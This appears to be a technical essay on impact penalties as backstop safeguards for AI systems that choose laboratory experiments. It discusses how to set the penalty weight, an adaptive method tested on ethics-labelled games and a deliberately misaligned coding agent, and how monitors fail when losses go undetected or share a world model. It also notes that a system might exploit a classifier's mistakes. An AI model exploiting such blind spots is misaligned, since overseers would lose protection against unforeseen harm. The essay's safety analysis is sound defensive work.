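The last row can have the smallest deviation or the largest, depending on how much of the tail the measure includes. If the measure covers the worst 5% of outcomes, it averages the 1% chance of disaster with four percentage points of harmless outcomes, and B still looks worse. A laboratory therefore has to decide how rare a disaster the measure should register.

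A tail measure also discards information. B's 0.25 in the middle column would be the same if its chance of contamination were 5% instead of 30%. It makes sense to subtract the expected deviation, which reflects that chance, and to apply the cap to the tail measure.

Tails are also hard to estimate from past records. If an experiment has a 1% chance of disaster, a laboratory that runs it 100 times has a 37% chance of never having one, and a model fitted to those disaster-free runs may estimate the tail measure as zero.

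### Setting the penalty weight

To subtract the penalty, a laboratory still has to choose a value for λ. Suppose it wants the highest score it can get while keeping the deviation at or below some limit. Lindner and colleagues describe λ as the Lagrange multiplier of that problem, meaning the weight at which maximizing the penalized score gives the same answer as maximizing the plain score under the limit. λ is therefore the minimum gain in score that the laboratory requires for each unit of added deviation. Moving from A to B adds 0.3 to the score and 0.075 to the deviation, a gain of 4 per unit, so a laboratory that sets λ above 4 rejects B.

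Staff can reason directly about the penalty for losing a material. The certain loss of one material is a deviation of 0.05, so at λ = 5 the penalty is 0.25, a quarter of the value of the best possible experiment. At λ = 12 the penalty is 0.6. A group that would never give up a material for less than half the value of its best possible experiment should set λ to at least 10.

Turner and colleagues interpret λ more loosely, as the designer's belief about how wrong the specified reward might be. A selector that scores experiments with a crude proxy for scientific value would then need a higher λ than one with a well-tested score. In their gridworlds, the default λ was 0.67, and side effects began to appear at small values. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached its goal. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the scaled penalty was 1 and the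 net reward for success was 1 − λ. These values don't transfer to a laboratory, because λ depends on the units of the score. If the bench scored experiments from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, λ would have to be 100 times as large to give the same ranking.

Designers often set λ by starting so high that the system does nothing, then lowering it until the system does something useful. Turner and colleagues suggest this to reduce the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that it "does not seem especially safe," because a designer could lower λ a million times with no effect and then skip the safe range in a single step. For a powerful enough system, they thought, the safe range might not exist, since even the news that the system had acted could change the world. Lindner and colleagues add that with a fixed step size, the search might jump from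 inaction to unsafe behavior every time.

Lowering λ in smaller steps does not always stop the selector from skipping a milder experiment. Suppose A is unavailable and the bench has two candidates: B, and a milder experiment F with a score of 0.4 and a deviation of 0.04. F beats idling only when λ is below 10. B beats idling whenever λ is below 12, and throughout that range it also outranks F. The selector therefore goes straight from idling to B and never recommends F, however slowly the designer lowers λ. With a cap of 0.05 on deviation, the selector would choose F.

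Subtracting the penalty gives a different answer from setting a cap here because the selector has to choose one whole experiment. Running B on 53% of nights and idling on the rest would have the same average deviation as F, 0.04, and a better average score, 0.48. Subtraction in effect requires F to beat that mix, even when nobody would accept B on any night. This is a reason to prefer a cap, or a cap combined with subtraction, when the candidates are few and very different.

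A laboratory can predict the effect of a new λ more easily than the designers of these agents, who have to retrain or replan to learn how an agent behaves. When a selector ranks a fixed list, its recommendation changes only at values of λ that staff can calculate in advance, such as 4 and 12. Before lowering λ, staff can list the experiments that would newly rank first and read their protocols. They can also run the selector on old candidate lists at each λ, much as Lindner and colleagues suggest testing a trading system on historical data and then on deliberately extreme inputs.

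This only catches harms that somebody recognizes on paper. Naiff and Goel doubt that people can always tell when they have left the safe range, since some long-term effects may be unforeseen. If contamination takes a month to show up and the laboratory lowers λ after every week in which it sees none, it will lower λ four more times before it learns that an earlier reduction was a mistake.

### Adjusting the weight after each loss

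The method that Overman and Bayati proposed in May 2026 keeps adjusting λ while the system works. Each of the evaluators whose scores replace AUP's attainable values can be a smaller AI model, a hand-written safety check, an estimate of uncertainty, or anything else that gives an action a number. If q_i(a) is evaluator i's score for action a, and a₀ is a designated cautious action such as doing nothing, the deviation is

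Δ(a) = Σ |q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|.

The evaluators do not have to agree on what is good. An action has a large deviation if their scores for it differ a lot from their scores for the cautious action. The system takes the action with the highest value of score − λΔ, and chooses the cautious one in a tie. It then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α).

The step size η sets how fast λ moves, and α is the average loss the user is willing to accept. Suppose η is 0.1 and α is 0.05. A run that does full harm raises λ by 0.095, and a clean run lowers it by 0.005, so 19 clean runs cancel one harmful one. That is one harmful run in 20, the 5% target. If harm is more frequent, λ rises and the system becomes more cautious.

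The method comes with a guarantee. Let λ̄ be a weight at and above which the cautious action always wins, and let λ₀ be the starting weight. After n steps,

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n.

Every loss above α raises λ, so the average loss can stay above α only if λ keeps rising. But λ can't rise far past λ̄, because from there the system takes only the cautious action, which does no harm, and λ falls again. The total excess is therefore at most a fixed amount, and the average excess shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows. The proof doesn't require the situations to be random or similar to earlier ones, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks them.

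The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the cautious action is always available and has zero loss, and that every other option has a positive deviation. The starting weight must be at most λ̄ + η, and the system must observe each loss exactly and immediately.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels ethical violations such as stealing or deception. One language model scored the available actions for their value in the game, and five weaker models evaluated them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The cautious action was the one with the fewest violations. The loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the system was not penalized for violations it could not avoid. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*.

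| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates followed the targets, and at the loosest target the penalty did not reduce the reward. In a second game, with a target of 10%, violations fell from 30.0% to 8.2%, but the penalty reduced the reward from 435 to 332. The method also kept violations near its targets in a test with a deliberately misaligned coding agent.

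The paper attributes the 6.2% to the short runs, in which the second term of the bound had not yet faded. At the 5% target, λ climbed to about 0.8, which made that term so large that the theorem alone could guarantee no better than about 13% after 100 steps. The good results therefore depended not only on the guarantee but also on how well the evaluators separated bad actions from harmless ones.

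Another experiment compared the method with a fixed λ in a gridworld where the agent harms wildlife by entering occupied squares. The number of animals rose and fell with the seasons. With violation rates matched at about 22.5%, the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjusted λ and 62 with the fixed one. The violation rate also varied much less between runs with the adjusted λ. A laboratory's risks also change, for instance when a bench switches from food dyes to air-sensitive reagents, so a λ that suited the earlier work may be wrong for the new work.

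### Applying the method to experiments

On the crystallization bench, the method would treat an idle night as the cautious action and a contamination as a loss. If B is the most tempting harmful experiment, λ̄ is 12. Starting from λ₀ = 0 with η = 0.1, the extra term in the bound is 121/n, which is still 12 percentage points after 1,000 runs. Starting from λ₀ = 12 reduces it to 0.1 points. The drawback is a long cautious period. With a 5% target, λ needs 1,600 clean runs to fall from 12 to 4, where B begins to outrank A. That delay seems worthwhile for a bench that can lose a quarter of its materials in one night.

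The requirement of positive deviation is harder to meet. Read literally, it already fails on the bench, because A has a deviation of 0. But A is harmless, and an appendix by Overman and Bayati shows that only options that can cause a loss need a positive deviation. The λ needed for safety is then at most the largest score advantage over the cautious action, divided by the smallest deviation of any harmful option. For B, that is 0.9/0.075 = 12. If the model captured only a trace of the contamination and gave B a deviation of 0.001, λ would have to reach 900.

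If the deviation is exactly 0 because the state representation omits the contamination, B keeps its score of 0.9 however high λ is. The feedback doesn't fix this, and by raising λ it can rank experiments with small, correctly predicted effects below B. Suppose staff record each contamination as a loss of 1 and clean the bench afterwards. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, each run of B raises λ by an average of 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.05) = 0.025, so after 400 runs λ has risen by about 10. At λ = 10, a much cleaner experiment with a score of 0.95 and a correctly measured deviation of 0.01 ends at 0.85, below B.

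A laboratory can at least notice this. If the assumptions hold, λ never exceeds λ̄ + η, which is 12.1 here. If λ does exceed that bound, at least one assumption must be false, and the most likely explanation is that some harmful experiment has no measured deviation. The selector should then stop and wait for a person, because raising λ further will not help.

The alarm works only if somebody records the losses. In the games, another call to a language model counted the violations at every step. In a lab, contamination could go unnoticed for up to 20 weeks, even if the lab checks one material every week. The guarantee still holds when losses are recorded up to D steps late, but the bound increases by D/n, where n is the number of experiments run. At 100 experiments a week, a 20-week delay makes D 2,000, which adds 20 percentage points to the bound after 10,000 experiments.

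Missed losses are worse than late ones. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the observed loss mostly average out over time if they are as likely to overstate it as to understate it. But a contamination that nobody notices always understates the loss. If staff detect half of the contaminations, the method holds the detected rate at 5% while the true rate can settle at 10%. If they detect none, every run counts as clean, λ drifts down, and the selector chooses riskier experiments.

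The basic update rule would let λ fall below zero, and the selector would then rank experiments higher for having more impact. A laboratory should set a floor on λ. The floor can only raise λ, so it does not weaken the bound. A floor of 5 would keep A ranked above B after any number of clean runs.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run rate and is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, for which they recommend separate monitoring of individual actions. A target of 0.1% over 36,000 runs allows 36 losses, which may be acceptable for spoiled batches but not for explosions. The method also needs some losses before it can learn anything. It therefore suits side effects that are frequent, cheap and quick to detect, such as wasted reagent or clogged tips. Other side effects need a fixed floor, a cap on the tail, or a reviewer.

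### Learning from people which side effects matter

A loss signal also requires someone to have decided what counts as a loss. People can supply that judgment a little at a time. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies a robot that starts with no knowledge of its side effects and learns a penalty by asking. The robot can ask a person to approve an action, correct it, choose the safer of two, or demonstrate a safe one. Some versions also ask how severe the side effect is.

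The robot turns each answer into a label of no side effect, mild or severe, with penalties of 0, 5 and 10. A classifier then extends the labels to situations people haven't judged. In one simulated task, the robot learns that breaking a vase on a carpet is mild and breaking one on a hard floor is severe. Because questions take up people's time, it groups similar situations and asks most about the groups where recent answers differed from its predictions. When choosing what kind of question to ask, it considers how much it has learned from each kind, how much effort answering takes and how likely it is to get an answer.

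In four simulated tasks, the method matched or beat the alternatives at avoiding side effects. The robot learned quickly from corrections, but someone had to watch it constantly. Learning from simple approvals took many more questions. In a navigation task where some damage was unavoidable, caution raised the average cost of reaching the goal from about 36 to 49, close to the 51 of an agent given the true penalties. The feedback came from simulations and recorded human play, and the researchers left user studies for later.

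Chemists could give the same kinds of answers about protocols. They could approve one, correct another by adding a wash, or say which of two leaves the bench cleaner. Comparisons need care, because the robot treats the option a person did not choose as unacceptable, even when both are safe. A laboratory that copied this rule would label harmless experiments as severe just because they came second.

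The method assumes that every action is safe until feedback indicates otherwise. It also assumes that feedback is accurate and immediate, and it counts only immediate effects as side effects. A chemist shown B's protocol before anyone knew about the seed crystals would have approved it in good faith, and the classifier would have applied that approval to similar experiments. For a backstop, it seems better to treat an unfamiliar kind of experiment as mildly harmful until somebody has judged it and the bench has passed a later check.

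Feedback is more useful for deciding how much a known change matters. Chemists can say which of the 20 materials they could do without, or whether a lost day is worse than a lost bottle of solvent, and their answers can set the weights in the deviation. Naiff and Goel suggest having people rate the impact of outcomes separately from their value, and training a separate classifier on those ratings so that they don't change the model's predictions about the world. They warn that a system might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. A selector that only ranks experiments can have a similar problem without learning to exploit anything, because an experiment is more likely to top a long list if the classifier underestimates its impact.

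The review rule can supply these labels without extra work, because a reviewer already judges the impact of every flagged experiment. But it only labels experiments with high deviations, so B would never reach a reviewer if its measured deviation were 0. A laboratory can correct for this by also sending a chemist a random 1% of the unflagged experiments, with photographs of the bench from the following morning. In a campaign of 36,000 runs, that is about 360 extra reviews. If B ran 100 times in that campaign, the chance that at least one of its runs would be reviewed is 63%.

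## Whether the penalty catches what the constraints miss

An impact penalty works as a backstop only if it stops harmful experiments that have already passed every explicit constraint. Its record on all harmful experiments matters less, because the constraints stop most of those anyway. The argument for adding a penalty has four premises:

1. Explicit constraints will miss some harmful experiments.
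2. Harm that nobody listed usually comes with a broad change in what the laboratory can do.
3. The selector's model predicts that change.
4. The penalty is large enough to alter the selector's choice.

### Testing the premises

The evidence that constraints miss harmful experiments is strong. Abbott could not have set a limit on a crystal form that nobody knew existed, and T2 chose its rupture disk without knowing about the second reaction in its process. AI-written protocols add another source of omissions. *Safe-SDL* calls the difference between a correctly written command and a safe one the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", and warns that language models can write plausible protocols with dangerous reaction conditions or steps in the wrong order.

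The link between unlisted harm and broad change is weaker. Lindner and colleagues explain that impact penalties assume people have already arranged the environment to suit themselves, so a large unplanned change will probably make it worse. This is a fair description of a laboratory bench, and contamination, corrosion and broken instruments all fit the pattern. But a technician can inhale a harmful vapor while the bench remains as usable as before. Many broad changes also do no harm, and a penalty that responds to them produces false alarms.

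The premise about prediction is the most doubtful. Lindner and colleagues study only side effects that would remain even if an oracle found the best policy for the specified reward. In effect, their system can predict that the vase will break, and breaks it because nothing in its reward discourages that. They leave harm caused by imperfect learning to a separate field, safe exploration. An experiment selector is more likely to cause damage that it failed to predict, as people did with ritonavir, and a penalty does little to prevent such damage.

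A laboratory can choose any penalty weight λ, but the right weight also depends on the model's forecast. If the model predicted only a tenth of experiment B's risk, λ would have to be ten times as large to rank experiment A above it, and a weight that high would also rule out many ordinary experiments.

Suppose half of the harmful experiments that pass the constraints involve broad change, the model predicts half of those changes, and the penalty alters the choice in 80% of the predicted cases. The penalty then stops 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20% of the harmful experiments that pass the constraints. These figures are invented, but they show that the penalty can be a weak backstop even when all three conditions are moderately favourable.

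### Four kinds of unmodeled effect

A side effect can escape the explicit constraints in four ways, and the penalty responds differently to each.

| Why the constraints miss it | Example | What the penalty does |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts it, but nobody set a limit | An experiment wears out most of a furnace lining | Lowers the score by about the right amount |
| The model predicts the variable wrongly | Residue lasts a year, and the model expects it to vanish in a week | Lowers the score by too little, or by too much if the error goes the other way |
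| The model lacks the variable | Seed crystals spread over a bench described by temperature, pressure and stocks | Nothing, unless another variable changes too |
| The harm leaves every measured option intact | A vapor gives a technician headaches | Nothing |

The penalty is most useful when the model predicts an effect that no constraint limits. Suppose a furnace lining has 100 firings left, and an unusually hot experiment would use up 60 of them. Four of the bench's 20 materials need the furnace, so the laboratory could make only 40% as many batches of those four. The scaled loss is 0.6 × 4/20 = 0.12, and with λ at 5 the penalty is 0.6, without anyone having to think of a limit on lining wear. An easier remedy is to have software list every variable that the model predicts and no constraint covers, so that a chemist can add limits. The penalty is still worth having for effects that become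 serious only in combination.

An impact penalty can miss harm to something it doesn't measure, as a 1958 nuclear test shows. *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences* (Hoerlin, 1976) describes the Teak explosion, 77 kilometers above Johnston Island in the Pacific. Planners expected a heat dose of at most 1 calorie per square centimeter on the island and a neighbouring bird refuge, and no damage. The dose was about 1 calorie, but afterwards people saw birds sitting or hopping helplessly on the docks. The flash had either blinded them or boiled off the oils that keep their feathers waterproof, which would have stopped them from diving for fish. A penalty based on heat and damage to materials would have been close to zero, even with an accurate heat forecast. The task force prepared a smoke screen to protect the refuge before the next test, after the first birds had already been harmed.

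Even with a perfect model, the penalty misses a harm that leaves every measured option intact. An explicit limit would protect the technician more reliably than an extra auxiliary goal, as in the case of solvent poured down a drain.

### Common-cause failure

Two safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Engineers call a single fault that defeats both a common-cause failure. Suppose laboratories consider 1,000 harmful experiments, and their explicit constraints miss 5% of them, or 50. If the penalty misses 20% of harmful experiments whether or not the constraints catch them, it misses 10 of those 50, so 1% of the harmful experiments get past both safeguards. If shared faults cause the penalty to miss 80% of the 50, then 40 experiments, or 4%, get past both.

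A test of the penalty's overall miss rate might not distinguish these outcomes. Suppose the penalty that misses 40 of the 50 also misses 160 of the 950 experiments that the constraints catch. Its overall miss rate is 200 in 1,000, the same 20% as the independent penalty. A laboratory that measured only this rate would expect the penalty to miss 10 of the 50, when it actually misses 40. To detect the difference, the laboratory has to test the penalty on hazards that the constraints miss.

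One test is to delete a known hazard from the list of constraints and check whether the penalty still stops the experiment. This test is too easy if the model keeps all its data about the hazard, because it then covers only effects that the model can predict. A harder version also deletes the relevant records. For ritonavir, that would mean training the model on data from before 1998 and asking it about the production runs of that year.

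A shared world model makes the 4% outcome more likely. *Safe-SDL* recommends simulating each request in a digital twin, then testing the simulated result against the constraints. An impact penalty would probably use the same simulation. If the simulation fails to predict that an experiment would contaminate the bench, the experiment passes the constraints and receives no penalty. *Safe-SDL* also warns that a failed sensor can corrupt the whole world model. For example, a pressure gauge that reads 2 bar too low would make the safety margin look larger and the experiment's impact look smaller.

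Using a separate model for the penalty would help with some of these failures. Suppose that 30 of the 40 experiments both safeguards miss involve hazards no one has recorded, and the other 10 involve mistakes peculiar to the shared model. A second model that corrects half of those 10 mistakes would reduce the total to 35. The gain would be larger if the second model were trained on different evidence, such as other laboratories' accident reports. A new network trained on the same records would probably have the same gaps. A large difference between the two models' forecasts would also be a good reason to ask a chemist.

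Separate sensors can detect errors and contamination, but they can't predict what a new kind of experiment will do. A second gauge would reveal the 2-bar error before the run, and a particle counter might detect contamination the next morning, in time to prevent a repeat.

### Starfish Prime

On July 9, 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear device 400 kilometers above Johnston Island. The test, called Starfish Prime, created an artificial radiation belt. Hess explains in *The Man-Made Radiation Belts* that the fragments of split uranium nuclei give off fast electrons, and that the Earth's magnetic field traps many of them. The trapped electrons spiral around the field lines, bounce back and forth along them about once a second, and drift around the planet in about an hour.

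The planners already knew about this kind of side effect. The physicist Nicholas Christofilos had proposed the idea in 1957, and three small nuclear tests called Argus confirmed it in 1958. Killian (1958), in *Preliminary Results of the ARGUS Experiment*, told the president that electrons from such an explosion might damage electronics. Anyone forecasting the effects of Starfish Prime could therefore have included the relevant variable.

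The forecasts of its size were much less accurate. In the spring of 1962, after criticism from British scientists, a panel of American scientists reviewed the planned tests. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1962), the panel expected the highest explosion to leave few trapped electrons, most of which would disappear within hours or days. That forecast was for a device of less than a megaton, so it does not apply exactly to Starfish Prime. But Hoerlin also describes the intensity and long life of the Starfish belt as unexpected. Brown, who analysed radiation data from the Telstar satellite, told Scientific American that the flow of electrons was "a hundred times what was predicted." Even just after the explosion, scientists doubted that it had measurably affected the natural radiation belt, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Two Weeks Before Bomb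 Effect Known*.

The electrons soon began to ruin satellites' solar cells. Hess reports that Ariel, a joint American and British satellite, stopped transmitting after about a week, and that two American satellites, TRAAC and Transit 4B, stopped after about a month. Their designers had not expected so much radiation. Telstar, launched the day after the explosion, lasted much longer because it had more resistant solar cells.

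The Argus tests had given a misleading impression of how long the electrons would last. Their electrons filled field lines that cross the equator at about 1.7 to 2.2 Earth radii from the planet's center, where energetic electrons had a lifetime of 6 to 10 days by Hoerlin's account. The Starfish belt was most intense between 1.2 and 1.4 Earth radii, where Hess gives a mean lifetime of about a year. Before 1962, physicists had only indirect estimates of these lifetimes, and the estimates differed widely.

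The table roughly estimates what a penalty based on such forecasts would have detected. It assumes that one week at the actual intensity is enough to disable Ariel and that the radiation fades exponentially, so the total dose equals the starting rate multiplied by the mean lifetime. It uses Brown's factor of 100 for intensity and the 8-day lifetime that the Argus results suggested.

| Starting intensity | Mean lifetime | Total dose, as a multiple of the dose that disables Ariel |
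|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of actual | 8 days | 0.01 |
| One hundredth of actual | 1 year | 0.5 |
| Actual | 8 days | 1.1 |
| Actual | 1 year | 52 |

With both errors, the model predicts that Ariel will receive about 1% of the dose that disables it. A penalty for lost satellites would have been close to zero, so no reasonable λ would have stopped the test. With only the lifetime corrected, the model still predicts that Ariel will keep working, although an older satellite with worn solar cells might fail. A model that gave even a 10% chance to the last row would have predicted an average loss of at least 0.3 satellites. A penalty could have counted that loss against the test if the planners had taken their uncertainty about intensity and lifetime seriously.

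A penalty on any change in the number of trapped electrons would have applied under almost every forecast, because the planners expected to add some. It would also have applied to Argus, although Hoerlin knew of no serious environmental complaints about it.

Many people who objected beforehand feared a different harm. Time mentioned a press report that the explosions might erase the inner part of the natural radiation belt, and Hess recalls that some European scientists predicted serious damage to it. Later measurements showed only a modest change in the belt's protons. The astronomer Bernard Lovell had asked that such tests go ahead only with international agreement. After the explosion, he complained that the new electrons had confused study of the natural belt. Hess confirmed that they hid any change in the natural electrons.

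Lovell complained that scientists had lost the option of observing the belt undisturbed. A penalty could have included those observations as an auxiliary goal. But given a forecast that most of the new electrons would disappear within days, it would have counted the loss as brief.

### Containment, trials, review and probability bounds

Containment limits where an experiment's effects can go, so nobody has to predict them exactly. If chemists run experiment B in a sealed enclosure with its own tools and waste bottle, any seed crystals it produces are much less likely to reach the shared bench. Containment can work even when the world model is wrong, so it complements explicit constraints better than a penalty based on the same model does. It still depends on blocking the right routes, because a chemist who carries the product out may carry seeds with it. It also makes harmless experiments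 slower and more expensive. For Starfish Prime, the nearest equivalent would have been shielding the satellites. Hess estimated that 2 grams of shielding per square centimeter would reduce the dose by a factor of about 100.

A small-scale trial can reveal an effect that nobody included in the model. Argus did this for radiation belts with explosions of 1 to 2 kilotons, roughly a thousandth the size of Starfish Prime. But it tested a different part of the magnetic field, where electrons disappear much faster. A laboratory trial has to reproduce the conditions that determine how far an effect spreads and how long it lasts. Reducing the volume doesn't protect against seed crystals, because a one-milliliter trial could still spread enough of them to ruin the bench. Chemists would need to run the trial in another room and test the surfaces afterwards.

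Expert reviewers can consider harms that the model and its auxiliary goals leave out, as Lovell did. They can also conclude that nobody knows the answer. In a 1957 letter quoted by Hoerlin, Duane Sewell wrote that his colleagues could not devise a model they trusted to predict the heat on the ground from the planned Teak explosion. Reviewers can't tell from a deviation of 0.01 alone whether it came from a well-tested forecast or a guess. But experts often rely on the same publications and past experiments as the model. The 1962 panel considered trapped electrons but expected too few to matter.

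Another approach puts an upper bound on the probability of a specified harm. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail estimates this probability before the system acts. A more cautious version would use the highest probability from any model that fits the data reasonably well. Suppose three models of experiment B give contamination chances of 0%, 2% and 30%, and the laboratory considers them 90%, 7% and 3% likely to be right, respectively. The average chance is about 1%, so B would pass a 5% limit. If the laboratory counts every model that is at least 2% likely to be right, the cautious estimate is 30%, and B fails.

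The same method can strengthen the impact penalty. With λ at 5, the average forecast gives B a penalty of only 0.013, but the most pessimistic of the three models gives 0.375, enough to put A ahead. But for almost any experiment, a large collection of models will probably contain one that predicts trouble. And if all the models omit seed crystals, even the highest estimate is zero.

| Safeguard | What people must know beforehand | Effect on harmless experiments |
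|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty | Which abilities to preserve, and how experiments change them | Lowers the rank of some |
| Containment | How effects could spread | Slows each contained experiment |
| Small-scale trial | Which conditions to reproduce | Delays the full experiment |
| Expert review | Enough to recognize a hazard, or to admit uncertainty | Takes up staff time |
| Probability bound | Which harm to assess, and which models are plausible | Rejects some |

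A penalty can lose more benefit through false alarms than it saves by preventing harm. Suppose 1,000 proposals pass the constraints, 10 of them are harmful, and the penalty blocks 5% of the other 990, or about 50. If those 50 experiments have an average score of 0.5, the laboratory loses 25 points of expected benefit. A penalty that stops 8 of the 10 harmful experiments is worthwhile if each would have done more than about 3 points of damage. If it stops only 2, each would have to do more than 12.5 points of damage, over 12 times the value of the best possible experiment. Sending flagged proposals to a chemist would recover much of the lost benefit but require 50 to 60 reviews.

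The blocked experiments may include some with unexpected benefits, such as the cost-free carbon capture that Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system discovering. Starfish Prime also had scientific benefits, since physicists could use its electrons to measure directly how long particles stay in the radiation belts. *Geophysical Effects of High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions of 1962* (Blau, 1964) lists about 170 publications on that year's American and Soviet tests, all from the next two years.

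Hoerlin later judged that the knowledge gained from the high-altitude tests outweighed the disadvantages. He also regretted that Uracca, a smaller test planned for 1,300 kilometers, was canceled after NASA's administrator objected to further nuclear explosions at such heights. He estimated that Uracca would have added very little to the existing radiation belts and taught physicists a good deal. He worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had proposed the test, so his judgment was not independent. But the case shows how a harmful experiment can lead people to reject a much milder one that resembles it.

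### Evidence from physical laboratories

Krakovna, Turner, Overman and their colleagues tested impact penalties in gridworlds, games and other software. The chemical plant that Lindner and colleagues describe is a thought experiment. These studies show that a penalty can change which actions a system prefers, but they cannot show how often it would catch a hazard that the constraints missed in a real laboratory.

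Software for physical laboratories provides more direct evidence about the safeguards that a penalty would supplement. Ren and colleagues let AI agents use only commands that engineers have reviewed, and describe approval mechanisms for riskier hardware actions. *Safe-SDL* places several checks between an AI system's request and the robots, so that if one check fails, another can contain the failure. It also locks the necessary equipment before the simulation and confirms the final state after the run. A laboratory could add an impact penalty after the simulation.

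Lindner and colleagues recommend testing a penalty in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the one where it will be used. For a laboratory, the last stage before real use could be a silent trial, in which the selector calculates the penalty for every experiment but doesn't use it in the ranking. Staff would check the bench regularly and compare the recorded penalties with any contamination they found. Because the penalty would not block any experiments, staff would also learn how many harmless ones it would have stopped.

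Such a trial could give a useful first answer with five incidents. A penalty that catches 80% of the harmful experiments that the constraints miss has a 74% chance of flagging at least four of the five, while one that catches only 20% has less than a 1% chance. At one incident per 1,000 runs, the trial would take about 5,000 runs, which is feasible for a highly automated laboratory but would take years on a bench that runs a few experiments a day.
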